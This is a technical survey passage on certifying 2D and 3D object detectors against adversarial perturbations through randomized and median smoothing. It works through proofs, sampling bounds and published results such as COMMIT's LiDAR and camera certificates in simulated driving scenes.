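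If the clean boxes overlap, the threshold t has to be higher to guarantee unique pairs. By the same argument that ruled out duplicates after non-maximum suppression, the pairs are unique if t > (1 + s)/2, where s is the largest IoU between any two clean boxes. A prover can compute s from the clean boxes before the proof begins.

Since real cars don't overlap in space, an IoU threshold just above 0.5 is usually enough for 3D boxes. In a camera image, when one car partly hides another, their boxes can easily have an IoU of 0.4, and the threshold would then have to exceed 0.7.

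Even an IoU threshold of 0.5 is hard to meet for small objects. Kirillov and colleagues found few matches at or below 0.5 among image segments, but the example pedestrian's box falls to 0.5 after a shift of only 0.27 m along its length. Lowering the threshold brings back the matching problem. *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026) notes that there can then be more matched pairs than true objects, so an evaluator has to count matched objects instead of pairs.

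*The most general manner to injectively align true and predicted segments* (2022) points out that other conditions also guarantee unique pairs. The proof above needs only that more than half of P lies inside its partner. For two boxes of equal size, this corresponds to an IoU above 1/3, which lets the pedestrian's box move by almost 0.4 m. But this condition alone would also accept a tiny box anywhere inside the clean one, so it needs a limit on size.

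### Turning a list into fixed slots

Smoothing requires a pairing for another reason. A smoothed detector combines thousands of noisy lists of boxes into one by taking medians, so corresponding numbers in the lists must first be matched. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this for 2D image detectors by converting each list into a vector of fixed length. Every box goes into a numbered slot, and the smoothed detector takes the median of each number in each slot across the lists.

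They fill the slots in three steps:

1. **Bin.** Divide the boxes by class, by location, or by both. For location, they use the cell of a 3 × 3 grid on the image that contains the box's centre.
2. **Sort.** Within each bin, order the boxes by score or by the location of their centres.
3. **Pad.** Fill the remaining slots with infinity, so that every vector has the same length.

Each slot also stores the class label as a number, which counts as certified only if its lower and upper limits are equal. Infinity marks an empty slot, so if a slot is empty in more than half of the noisy copies, its median is infinite and the smoothed detector reports no box there. If only the certified upper limit is infinite, the detector reports a box, but some perturbation might remove it.

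The two pedestrians show why the order matters. Suppose the rear one has the higher score in 55% of the noisy copies and the front one in the other 45%, while both boxes stay almost still. With sorting by score, the first slot holds a centre at y = −3.0 m in 55% of the copies and at −2.1 m in 45%. The median is −3.0 m. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a perturbation of size ε can raise the 45% to at most

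Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.45) + ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This reaches 50% at ε = 0.13σ. Beyond that, the median might jump to the front pedestrian, so the certified interval has to stretch from −3.0 to −2.1 m. A box at the far end doesn't overlap the original at all, so the certificate guarantees an IoU of zero. The second slot has the same problem in reverse.

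Chiang and colleagues certify perturbations of up to 1.44σ (ε = 0.36, σ = 0.25). At that size, swaps in more than about 7.5% of the copies are enough to stretch the interval.

Sorting by location fixes this example, because movements of a few centimetres never reorder people who are 0.9 m apart. It does not help when a box disappears. If the detector misses the first pedestrian in 10% of the noisy copies, the second moves into the first slot in those copies, and the interval widens once ε exceeds 1.28σ. Bins limit this shifting, since a missing pedestrian cannot move any box in the bin for cars. But an object whose centre is close to the border between two cells can land in either, leaving its slot in the other empty.

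The table shows the effect on YOLOv3 with 5,000 everyday photographs. Certified AP is a lower limit on average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under any perturbation of the stated size. The original detector has an AP of 48.66% without perturbation.

| Bins | AP, sorted by score | AP, sorted by location | Certified AP, sorted by score | Certified AP, sorted by location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
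| None | 17.60% | 21.51% | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| Class | 25.27% | 29.75% | 2.67% | 3.32% |
| Location | 27.48% | 28.90% | 3.23% | 2.67% |
| Class and location | 30.32% | 32.04% | 3.97% | 4.18% |

The network and the noise are the same in every row. Better slots alone more than triple the certified AP, although it remains very low. They also raise the ordinary AP by about half or more, because misaligned slots damage the smoothed boxes even without an attack. The median treats each number separately, so it can combine numbers from different objects. Suppose three objects appear equally often in one slot, with centres at (10, 0), (12, 6) and (20, 2). The median centre is (12, 2), which is not the centre of any of the three objects.

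Bins have to be fixed in advance, because the smoothed detector must apply the same rule to the clean and the altered input, and it doesn't have the clean boxes when it runs on an altered input. Filling each slot with the box nearest to a particular clean box would therefore break the proof. For LiDAR, the bins could be cells on the ground, which would separate cars that hide one another in a camera image.

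### Smoothing the whole list at once

Slots become unnecessary if the smoothed detector picks one complete output instead of a median for each number. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) describes such a method for any kind of output with a suitable distance d. The method computes the outputs for many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of those outputs, and reports the ball's centre. A ball here is the set of all outputs within a given distance of its centre, as measured by d.

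The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let g(x) be the reported centre. Suppose a ball of radius R around g(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every altered input x′ in the perturbation set. The smallest ball that contains half of the outputs for x′ then has a radius of at most R, and its centre is g(x′). One ball contains more than half of these outputs and the other at least half, so they must share some output y. By the triangle inequality:

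d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ d(g(x), y) + d(y, g(x′)) ≤ 2R

Kumar and Goldstein approximate the smallest ball because finding it exactly is infeasible for many distance functions. They center the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to all the others. Its radius is at most twice the optimum, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. The method also needs a second set of samples to estimate R, and the final certificate holds with 99% confidence.

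The face detector experiment used 1 − IoU as the distance between a single clean box and a single perturbed one. With ε twice the noise level, the median certified distance over fifty photographs stayed below 0.2, which corresponds to an IoU of at least 0.8 between the two boxes. The experiment used 5,000 samples to choose the centre and 10,000 to certify it. Each example in all the paper's experiments took one to three minutes on one graphics processor.

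For a list of boxes, what the certificate guarantees depends on the choice of distance. If we use 1 − IoU again, treating all the boxes as a single region of space, a certified distance of 0.2 would not show that the pedestrian is still on the list. The example car has a volume of 11.52 m³ and the pedestrian 0.83 m³, so losing the pedestrian would change the distance by only 0.07.

GOSPA is a better fit because it satisfies the triangle inequality and adds a penalty for each missing box. It also ignores order, so the two pedestrians could swap ranks in 45% of the copies without affecting the certificate. The reported list would always be one that the detector produced for some noisy copy, so it could not mix numbers from different objects.

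Boxes that appear in only some of the noisy outputs would still be a problem. At ε = 2σ and with Kumar and Goldstein's settings, R has to cover at least 98.3% of the noisy outputs. If the pedestrian is missing from 5% of them, R is at least 1 m with the GOSPA values above, and the certified distance is at least 3 m. That distance permits three missing boxes, even if the boxes for every other object stay the same. The calculation would also be slow, because choosing a centre from 5,000 lists takes about 12.5 million comparisons, each of which requires an optimal assignment.

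## How does median smoothing bound a predicted box?

After sorting and binning have given each object its own slot, a smoothed detector has one value from each noisy copy of the scan for every number that describes a box. It must reduce these to a single value that should change as little as possible when the scan changes. Median smoothing takes the middle value. The usual guarantee for an average is nearly useless for box coordinates, although smoothing methods for classifiers rely on averages.

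### Why not take the average?

Take one output number, such as the forward coordinate of a car's centre, and suppose it always lies between limits L and U. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, added to every input number. If the average over the noise is m, then after any perturbation of total size ε the average still lies between these two values:

L + (U − L) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − L)/(U − L)) ± ε/σ)

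As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose the coordinate can range from 0 to 80 m, the average is 20 m and ε is half of σ. The average is a quarter of the way up the range, and Φ⁻¹(0.25) is −0.67. Subtracting and adding 0.5 gives −1.17 and −0.17, for which Φ is 0.12 and 0.43. Multiplying these by 80 m gives the certified bounds, 9.6 and 34.5 m.

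The formula uses only the average of the noisy predictions, so the interval is just as wide when they are all within 5 cm of each other. The interval also has to cover a detector with the same 20 m average that returns 80 m for a quarter of the noise and 0 m for the rest. For that detector, the perturbation can raise the share of 80 m predictions from 25% to 43%.

The bound also depends on the permitted range, which has nothing to do with the car. If that range were 160 m instead of 80 m, the interval would widen to 7.9–41.2 m, and with no upper limit there would be no bound. Chiang and colleagues note that the bound is loosest in the middle of the range, so in an image it protects boxes near the centre least.

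For the same perturbation, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy predictions. If these two percentiles are within 5 cm of each other, the certified interval is at most 5 cm wide, whatever the range.

### The percentile theorem

Let f(x) be one output number, G the Gaussian noise, and h_p(x) the value below which a share p of the noisy predictions f(x + G) fall. The median is h_0.5. The theorem of Chiang and colleagues states that for every perturbation δ of size at most ε:

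h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x)

a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

For the median, a is Φ(−ε/σ) and b is Φ(ε/σ). The proof of the upper limit has three steps:

1. Take any set of inputs that the noisy input x + G hits with probability b. Moving the centre of the noise by δ multiplies its density at each point by a factor that grows in the direction of δ. Among all sets with probability b, the one that loses most is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, where the factor is smallest. Along δ the noise is an ordinary normal variable, so the probability of that set falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − |δ|/σ). No other set can fall lower.
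2. Now choose the set of inputs for which f is at most h_b(x). Its probability around x is at least b. By step 1, its probability around x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − ε/σ), which equals p.
3. At least a share p of the noisy predictions around x + δ are therefore no larger than h_b(x), so h_p(x + δ) cannot be larger either.

The same argument applied to −f gives the lower limit.

Step 1 needs Gaussian noise, but no step assumes anything about f. f can be any number a program computes from the scan, including one computed after confidence thresholding and non-maximum suppression. Smoothing therefore works for detectors far too large for provers that compute bounds layer by layer.

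### From percentiles to samples

Nobody can compute the exact percentiles of a large network's output, so a prover estimates them by sampling:

1. Draw n noisy copies of the scan, run the base detector on each, and put the boxes into their slots.
2. Sort the n values of each box parameter from smallest to largest.
3. For the upper limit, pick the value at rank q. This value is too low only if at least q of the copies gave results below h_b(x), and each copy does so with probability at most b. The limit is therefore valid with at least this confidence:

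   Σ C(n, i) · bⁱ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to q − 1

We choose the smallest q for which this confidence is high enough. For the median, the lower limit is the value at rank n + 1 − q. A 3D box has seven parameters with two limits each, and all 14 limits must hold together. For 95% overall confidence, each limit may fail with probability 5%/14, or 0.36%. Dividing the 5% by 14 is valid even though all the limits come from the same noisy copies.

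With 1,000 copies, the ranks are:

| Perturbation size | Exact percentiles | Ranks used, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 30.9 and 69.1 | 270 and 731 |
| 1σ | 15.9 and 84.1 | 128 and 873 |
| 2σ | 2.3 and 97.7 | 11 and 990 |
| 2.5σ | 0.6 and 99.4 | 1 and 1,000 |

In the last row, the prover already has to use the smallest and largest values it has seen. The largest value is too low only if all n copies fall below h_b(x), which has probability at most bⁿ. For n = 1,000, bⁿ is at most 0.36% as long as b is at most 0.9944, which corresponds to ε = 2.53σ. For any larger perturbation, 1,000 samples cannot give a finite bound at this confidence, however closely the predictions agree.

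The maximum grows slowly with more samples, reaching 3.26σ with 10,000 copies and 3.86σ with 100,000. Certifying ten objects together instead of one involves 140 limits, which lower the maximum only from 2.5σ to 2.4σ. Increasing σ raises the maximum in proportion, but the base detector then has to find objects in a noisier scan.

The formula Chiang and colleagues printed sums from 1 to q, which selects a rank one too low. With q = n, the largest sample would count as an upper limit for almost any percentile. The mistake matters little at the settings of their main experiments, where it moves each limit by one value out of 2,000.

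The theorem bounds the exact median, but the detector that a car would run reports the median of a finite sample. With 1,000 copies, the sample median lies between the true 46th and 54th percentiles about 99% of the time. To cover this error, a prover can apply the theorem with p = 0.54 for the upper limit and p = 0.46 for the lower, instead of 0.5 for both. For a perturbation of size 0.5σ, this raises the upper limit from the exact 69th percentile to the 73rd.

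### The 2020 experiments

Chiang and colleagues tested median smoothing on 2D boxes in everyday photographs, without retraining any detector. They made 2,000 copies of each image, added noise with σ = 0.25 to each copy, passed it through a separate network that removes noise, and ran YOLOv3 on the result. They set each limit's confidence at 99.999% and describe no correction for using several limits together. By the same addition as in step 4, 1,000 limits would still all hold at once with at least 99% confidence.

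The certificates cover perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.36. In a 640 by 480 colour image with values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that size spread evenly changes each value by about 0.1 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. An attacker could also concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels.

Even with the best slots, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's AP from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the certified AP was only 4.2%. The certified AP is low partly because of how it is calculated. A box is certifiably correct if its label cannot change and its worst-case IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. Precision is the number of such boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that any perturbation could produce, so every slot that might be filled adds to the denominator.

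The effect is clearest in a smaller test on 500 images, which kept only boxes scoring at least 0.8:

| Perturbation size | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary scores) | 89.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.10 (0.4σ) | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 (1σ) | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 (1.44σ) | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 (2σ) | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. At 0.36, more than half of the objects that the smoothed detector found still have a certificate. Precision drops much faster because the certificates allow many extra boxes. They still limit the number of extra boxes, because no perturbation in the set can put a box in a slot whose lower limit is infinite.

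Without the noise-removing network, ordinary AP falls from 32.0% to 9.5% and certified AP from 4.2% to 0.4%, because YOLOv3 was not trained on such noise. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN both beat YOLOv3 on clean images, with APs of 51.3% and 50.5%, but their certified APs are lower, at 1.7% and 1.5%.

When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector directly, recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certificates probably understate its robustness by a wide margin. That is plausible, but their attack estimated its direction from five noisy copies at a time, and a stronger attack might lower recall further.

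The amount of computation is a more basic obstacle. At 2,000 copies per scan, a LiDAR sensor that turns 20 times a second would require 40,000 detector runs per second.

Later work has mostly taken other directions. Brückner and colleagues give absolute proofs and Liu and colleagues estimate failure rates, but neither group reports a worst-case certified AP for photographs with many objects. Huang and colleagues apply median smoothing to 3D boxes instead. None of these projects therefore has a newer figure that is directly comparable with 4.2%. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described median smoothing as attractive because it covers both coordinates and classes.

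### Medians of a heading

The theorem treats every output as a number on a line, but headings wrap around at 360°. Suppose the noisy headings of a car are spread evenly between 3° to the left and 3° to the right of straight ahead. On a scale from 0° to 360°, half of them lie between 0° and 3° and the other half between 357° and 360°. The median falls where the two groups meet in the sorted list, at 3° or 357°, so the smoothed detector reports one of the most extreme headings instead of the central one. For a perturbation of 0.5σ, the certified interval runs from 1.9° to 358.1°, which covers nearly the whole circle but excludes straight ahead.

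On a scale from −180° to 180°, the same predictions give a median of 0° and an interval from −1.1° to 1.1°. But the problem then affects oncoming cars, whose headings are near ±180°, where this scale is cut. The prover also can't use the clean scan to choose a different cut for each car, because the cut, like the bins, has to be fixed in advance.

One remedy is to smooth the sine and cosine of the heading separately, then convert their limits into an arc. Neither the sine nor the cosine jumps at any heading, so the arc in the example is again about 1.1° either way, wherever the scale begins. Each box then has eight numbers instead of seven, and 16 limits instead of 14.

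Flipped headings can still leave the heading unbounded. If the detector flips the car's box by 180° on 30% of the noisy copies, a perturbation of size 0.52σ could raise that share to 50%. For larger perturbations, the limits on the cosine run from about −1 to 1 and, combined with a sine near zero, no longer exclude any heading. Smoothing the sine and cosine of twice the heading would still certify the line along which the car lies, but not which end is the front.

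Kumar and Goldstein's centre smoothing also avoids the cut if it measures the distance between headings as the smaller angle between them. Its guarantee is looser, however, and allows a change of about 4° instead of 1.1° if the method outputs 0° in the example.

### Mixed boxes and missing ones

For a single number, the median over an odd number of noisy copies is always a value that the detector predicted for at least one copy. A box built from medians can mix values from different copies, even when the detector finds the same car in all of them. Suppose the detector predicts a car 4.0 m long at a heading of 10° for one third of the copies, 4.2 m at 0° for another third, and 4.4 m at 20° for the rest. The medians are 4.2 m and 10°, a combination that the detector didn't predict for any copy.

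This mixing can make the reported box worse, but the certificate remains valid because the intervals apply to the medians, and a minimum IoU computed over all combinations of values within them also covers the mixed box. The drawback, as with any separate intervals, is that they don't capture how length and position are related.

Smoothing the quantity that matters can sometimes avoid the loss. A program can compute the position of the car's rear face in every noisy run and smooth it as another output. If that face stays at 18.0 m while the length and centre vary together, its certified interval has zero width. The certificate applies to this separately reported position, which may differ slightly from the rear face of the median box.

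Missing boxes cause a subtler error by raising the median, because empty slots contain infinity, which sorts after every real value. If a pedestrian is missing from 40% of 1,000 copies, the middle of the list is the 500th of 600 real values. The smoothed detector therefore reports roughly the 83rd percentile of the real predictions for every parameter, so the box is shifted forwards and to the left, and is too long, too wide and too tall.

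Missed detections affect the upper limits first. According to the ranks above, a pedestrian must be detected in at least 873 of 1,000 copies for a finite upper limit at 1σ, and in at least 990 at 2σ. A pedestrian missed in 5% of the copies therefore has a finite upper limit at 1σ but an infinite one at 2σ. A distant pedestrian with only a few LiDAR points may fail this requirement well before the position of the box becomes uncertain.

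### What Gaussian noise on points covers

For a LiDAR scan, adding Gaussian noise to the point coordinates certifies against shifts of the existing points. To cover shifts with a total size of up to 0.5 m, σ must be at least 0.2 m, because the limit with 1,000 copies is 2.5σ. Noise of that size typically moves each point by about 35 cm, more than half the width of the example pedestrian's box.

If an attacker spreads the 0.5 m evenly over 400 points on a car, each point moves by only 2.5 cm. The detector therefore has to cope with random shifts about 14 times as large as the 2.5 cm shifts the certificate covers. The trade-off is better if the attacker concentrates on a few points, because the same certificate allows one point to move by the full 0.5 m.

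The bound doesn't cover added or deleted points, because the theorem compares two lists of numbers of the same length, and adding or deleting a point changes the length. Moving a point far away would imitate deleting it, but a move of 1 m already exceeds the total perturbation allowed. The bound therefore doesn't apply when rain creates false reflections or an object blocks some of the beams. Covering such changes requires a different kind of noise, such as random deletion of points, and a new version of step 1 in the proof.

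### Guarantees that hold with a chosen probability

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, begin with the base network and ask how often a single noisy run gives an acceptable output. The user sets an accepted range for each output and a probability P. If the share of noisy runs within the range is at least p_A on the clean input, it remains at least P for every perturbation up to:

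ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P))

With several outputs, the smallest of these values applies. If 99% of noisy runs place a car's centre within 0.3 m of the right position, the certificate extends to 1.04σ for P = 90% and to 2.33σ for P = 50%. The 50% case reduces to the percentile theorem, because the median lies inside any interval that contains more than half of the values.

The probability applies to each output separately. If each of a box's seven parameters is in range with probability 90%, the guarantee for all seven together may be as low as 30%. One could instead accept every box whose IoU with the true box is at least 0.7 and certify that condition directly, without bounding IoU from separate intervals for each parameter.

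The paper also studies averages, but its usable certificates for them require outputs with known limits. A later method, α-smoothing, removes that requirement. It discards a share α of the values at each end of the sorted list and averages the rest, so it lies between the average and the median. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, give an example with 50 copies, each with a 90% chance of giving an acceptable value. If the method discards ten values at each end, the result has about a 99% chance of being acceptable, because it takes more than ten bad values to spoil it. They tested the method on networks that estimate a camera's position from a photograph, with tolerances of 1 or 5 m.

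### Averages with a known spread

The average looked hopeless at the start because the bound ignored how closely the predictions agreed. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, include that information. If s is the standard deviation of the noisy predictions, a perturbation of size r moves their average by at most:

s · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1)

Predictions that agree to within 5 cm have a standard deviation of at most 2.5 cm. For r = 0.5σ, the average then moves by at most 1.3 cm, compared with more than 10 m under the first bound.

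They tighten this further by estimating g, the steepest rate at which the average changes with the input. The bound becomes:

√(s² − σ²g²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + r · g

The term σ²g² is the part of the variance that a linear trend explains. If the output is linear in the input, the first part of the bound is zero and only r · g remains. At r = 2σ, this allows a shift of 2s, whereas the formula without g allows 7.3s.

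Rare outliers are still a weakness. Suppose one noisy copy in 1,000 places the car at 80 m instead of 20 m. The standard deviation rises to 1.9 m and the first of these two bounds, at 0.5σ, rises to about 1 m, while the median hardly changes. A sample of 1,000 copies also has a 37% chance of containing no such outlier, which would make the estimated spread far too small. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that their confidence intervals become exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

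Their experiments cover the rotation of handwritten digits and the age of faces. For digits, with a tolerance of 10°, the average certified perturbation was 0.210 with median smoothing and 0.120 with α-smoothing. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 90% setting is a statistical confidence level in one method and a required success rate in the other. In a separate check at a different noise level, an attack broke the certificate for two of 100 digits, which they attribute to sampling error. Median smoothing also treats the angle as an ordinary number, so it does not solve the problem of the cut.

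### Keeping several answers apart

Averages and medians return one answer, even when the noisy predictions fall into separate groups. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) applies α-smoothing within each group. The smoothed predictor then returns one group's result at random, with probability proportional to the group's size.

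To certify the smoothed output, the method uses a first batch of noisy copies to find groups of predictions and place a region around each group. It then uses a fresh batch to estimate how often predictions fall into each region, with a correction for the number of groups. The certificate is a lower limit on the probability that the smoothed output lands in one of the regions, for every perturbation up to a given size.

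One test of the clustered method used predicted vehicle paths from a driving simulator, in which an oncoming driver either turns left or waits. A car that relied on the clustered predictions made a risky decision to go in 2.5% of 200 cases, compared with 16.5% for α-smoothing and 7.5% for plain averaging. In a second test, a simulated drone had to fly around obstacles on either side. In one set of 100 flights, it crashed 10 times with the clustered method, 36 times without smoothing, and 41 times with α-smoothing, which steered it towards the middle.

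Predictions for a car have the same structure when the detector sometimes flips the car's heading, and clustering could separate the two narrow arcs of predicted headings. But the detector would then return the wrong direction in some runs, and the certificate would allow both directions unless the user excluded one.

Figueiredo and colleagues build the groups around the clean input and also note that the guarantee requires the same groups for every altered input nearby. A detector on the road would therefore need groups chosen in advance.

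Among the alternatives to median smoothing described here, only centre smoothing was tested on detector boxes in these papers, in an experiment with a face detector. The papers report no such test for the clustered method, RS-Reg, α-smoothing or the higher-order bounds.

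## What has been certified for 3D detectors so far?

The main certificate for 3D boxes so far is COMMIT, by Huang and colleagues. It uses median smoothing to certify the box around a car ahead when the car turns or is at a different distance, for detectors that use a camera, a LiDAR sensor or both. A brief literature search found no later certificate for a LiDAR or camera–LiDAR detector.

### Cutting a turn into slices

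Smoothing limits the effect of a perturbation by its total size (ℓ2 norm), which is large when a solid object moves because all its points move. If 1,000 LiDAR points on a car each move by 10 cm, the total is 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2 m. With 1,000 noisy copies, smoothing can cover at most about 2.5σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.3 m, and noise that strong would scatter the points well beyond the car's outline. In a 30° turn, points about 1.5 m from the axis each move by 78 cm, for a total of 25 m.

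Huang and colleagues take advantage of the fact that a single number, an angle or a distance, describes the whole motion. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the range of motion into slices, 600 of them for turns and 500 slices of 1 cm for distances.
2. For each slice, measure how much the image and the point cloud change between its two ends. Call these changes M_x and M_p.
3. Run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the input at the start of the slice. The percentile theorem then gives limits on the confidence score and on each number of the box for any change up to that size.
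4. Join the slices. The lowest score limit found in any slice holds for the whole range, and so does the lowest IoU limit.

Within a 0.1° slice, the same 1,000 points move by only 2.6 mm each, so the ℓ2 norm of the total displacement is 8 cm. If the coordinates are in metres, this is about a third of the σ of 0.25 that the rotation tests use.

The image and the point cloud get separate noise levels, σ_x and σ_p. In the percentile theorem, this expression takes the place of ε/σ:

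√((M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)²)

The proof rescales the point coordinates until both inputs have the same noise level, then applies the ordinary theorem. Separate levels make sense because brightness and position have different units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range but only 25 cm in space. But Huang and colleagues set both levels to 0.25 for turns and both to 0.5 for distances in their experiments, so the results don't show what separate tuning could achieve.

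Cutting the motion into slices works well for one kind of motion, but the number of detector runs grows quickly when several are combined. The rotation test needs 600,000 detector runs per scene. Covering every combination of angle and distance with slices of the same size would take 300,000 slices and 300 million runs.

### The assumption behind the slices

Step 2 compares only the two ends of a slice. The certificate therefore assumes that within a small enough slice, no two inputs differ by more than the inputs at its ends. Huang and colleagues call this the fine partition assumption. As evidence, their appendix plots the distances between camera images at random positions for six simulated locations, but it gives no proof and no such plots for point clouds.

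Point clouds need this check more. The theorem compares two lists of the same points, but as a car turns, some laser beams that hit its edge start to miss it and hit something else. If a beam moves from the car at 12 m to a wall at 20 m, its point jumps by 8 m within one slice. That is 32 times a σ of 0.25 m, which is far too large to certify. Since many scenes did receive certificates, either the simulated points changed more smoothly or the calculation of M_p treats such jumps differently. The paper's definition of the transformation doesn't specify which.

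### The correct box moves with the car

When the car moves, the reference box has to move with it. Write z for the angle or distance, T(x, z) for the input with the car moved to z, and B(z) for the true box there. The specification should be:

for every z in the range, the box in f(T(x, z)) has an IoU of at least t with B(z)

Parameter bounds need the same adjustment. If a car with original heading θ turns by z, a heading tolerance of 5° becomes d(θ′, θ + z) ≤ 5°.

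The pseudocode published by Huang and colleagues is unclear about which true box the method uses. It compares the predicted box in every slice with one "ground truth" box, whose symbol does not depend on the slice. However, the results imply that this box must move. One detector, CLOCs, has a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in 48% of scenes over the full range from 10 to 15 m. If the box were fixed, the car would be at least 2.5 m away from it at one end of that range. For a car 4 m long, even a detector that followed the car perfectly would then have an IoU of at most 0.23 with the fixed box.

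The true box also moves slightly within each slice, but this barely weakens the guarantee. After a move of 1 cm, the example car's true box has an IoU of 0.995 with the old one. Since 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, a certified IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box at the start of the slice guarantees at least 0.495 with the true box at the end.

It matters much more whether the method combines the slices before or after it bounds the IoU. One of the paper's theorems first combines the limits on each box parameter across all slices. If a car can be anywhere along 5 m of road, the resulting interval for its centre is about 5 m wide, which is too wide to give a useful IoU bound. The pseudocode avoids this by computing an IoU bound for each slice and keeping the lowest.

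Even when the true box moves with the car, the rotation test is lenient at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A detector whose box did not turn at all would pass over the whole range, because the example car's old box still has an IoU of 0.59 after a 30° turn. Showing that the detector's box follows the turn would require a bound on the heading or a higher threshold. The distance test is stricter, because a box that stayed in place would fail after 1.3 m.

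### The tests in a driving simulator

A recorded scan shows the car in only one position, so Huang and colleagues generated their scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed the sensor car at 15 random points on one map and put one car of interest in front of it. They then varied that car's colour, the buildings and the pedestrians to produce 62 scenes for turning the car and 62 for changing its distance. The red and black cars appear at only four of the 15 points, which limits the variety of the scenes.

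They tested five detectors:

- MonoCon, which uses only a camera
- SECOND, which uses only LiDAR
- CLOCs, which combines SECOND with an image detector
- FocalsConv and MVX-Net, which also use both sensors.

All five detectors score a perfect AP on ordinary simulated scenes. On KITTI's real scans, their AP for cars at moderate difficulty ranges from 19% for MonoCon to 86% for MVX-Net, so the simulated scenes are easier.

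Each scene gets two separate certificates, one for detection at a score of at least 0.8 and one for an IoU of at least 0.5. The detection certificate uses the highest score of any box labelled as a vehicle. The table gives the share of scenes that passed. The "searched" columns show how many scenes still passed with the same smoothed detectors at the worst angle found by searching in steps of 0.01°.

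| Detector | Turn up to | Detection, certified | Detection, searched | IoU, certified | IoU, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 20° | 75.81% | 80.65% | 0% | 74.19% |
| MonoCon | 30° | 75.81% | 80.65% | 0% | 3.23% |
| SECOND | 20° | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SECOND | 30° | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54.84% |
| CLOCs | 20° | 50.00% | 50.00% | 69.35% | 98.39% |
| CLOCs | 30° | 50.00% | 50.00% | 53.23% | 98.39% |
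| FocalsConv | 20° | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FocalsConv | 30° | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The table omits MVX-Net because the paper's results for it contain an error. For turns of up to 30°, the paper reports a certified detection rate of 99.71%, but a search found a rate of only 93.55%. A certified rate is a lower bound, so it cannot be higher than the rate a search finds. Also, no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.71%.

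The stated confidence of 95% applies to each scene separately, so about three of 62 certificates could be wrong on average. For the IoU certificate, the pseudocode divides the permitted 5% failure probability among the slices but not among the 14 limits on the box's seven parameters. Adding 5% for each limit gives an upper bound of 70% on the failure probability per scene, although the real probability is probably much lower. Correcting this would only lower the largest change that a slice may contain from 2.35σ to 2.26σ.

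### Detection and position can come apart

Huang and colleagues summarise the rotation results as certified detection in all scenes and a certified IoU in 53.23%, but these figures come from different detectors. FocalsConv has certified detection in all scenes but no certified IoU. CLOCs has a certified IoU in 53.23% but certified detection in only half the scenes.

For use on the road, both certificates must hold in the same scene. CLOCs has certified detection in 31 of the 62 scenes and a certified IoU in 33. The paper doesn't report how many scenes have both, but the number must be between 2 and 31. For every other detector in the table, no scene has both at 30°.

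FocalsConv really does misplace the car. From 15° upwards, the search found an angle in every scene at which the IoU dropped below 0.5, so a better proof could not certify these scenes at that threshold. But the appendix shows that the IoU stays above 0.3, so the detector still confidently reports a car in roughly the right place.

SECOND has the opposite problem. Its boxes are accurate enough for turns of up to 20°, but its scores drop below 0.8. With a score threshold of 0.5, its detections are certified in every scene for turns of up to 25°, according to the appendix. The zero in the table therefore depends on the threshold. Smoothing may contribute to the low scores, because noise with σ = 0.25 m typically moves each point by more than 40 cm.

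The results for CLOCs show more directly that smoothing can lower a detector's scores. For turns of up to 20°, CLOCs keeps a score of at least 0.8 in every scene without smoothing, but in half the scenes with it. At 30°, the smoothed detector does better, and the original keeps that score in only 3% of scenes.

### Loose bounds or fragile detectors?

CLOCs passes the attack search in 61 scenes but has a certificate in only 33 of them. In most of the other 28, the certificate probably fails because the bound is loose. A weak attack is a less convincing explanation here than usual, because the motion has only one parameter and the search tries 6,000 angles between −30° and 30°. It can miss a failure only in the tiny gaps between those angles.

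Results at higher thresholds support this. In 42 scenes, the search never found an IoU below 0.8 for CLOCs at turns of up to 30°. Yet according to the appendix, every detector's certified rate falls to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, so none of the rotation certificates reaches KITTI's 0.7 threshold for cars.

The percentile limits and the IoU formula both contribute to the looseness. Huang and colleagues don't measure how much each contributes, but recomputing the IoU bounds with the heading intervals split into slices would help to show this.

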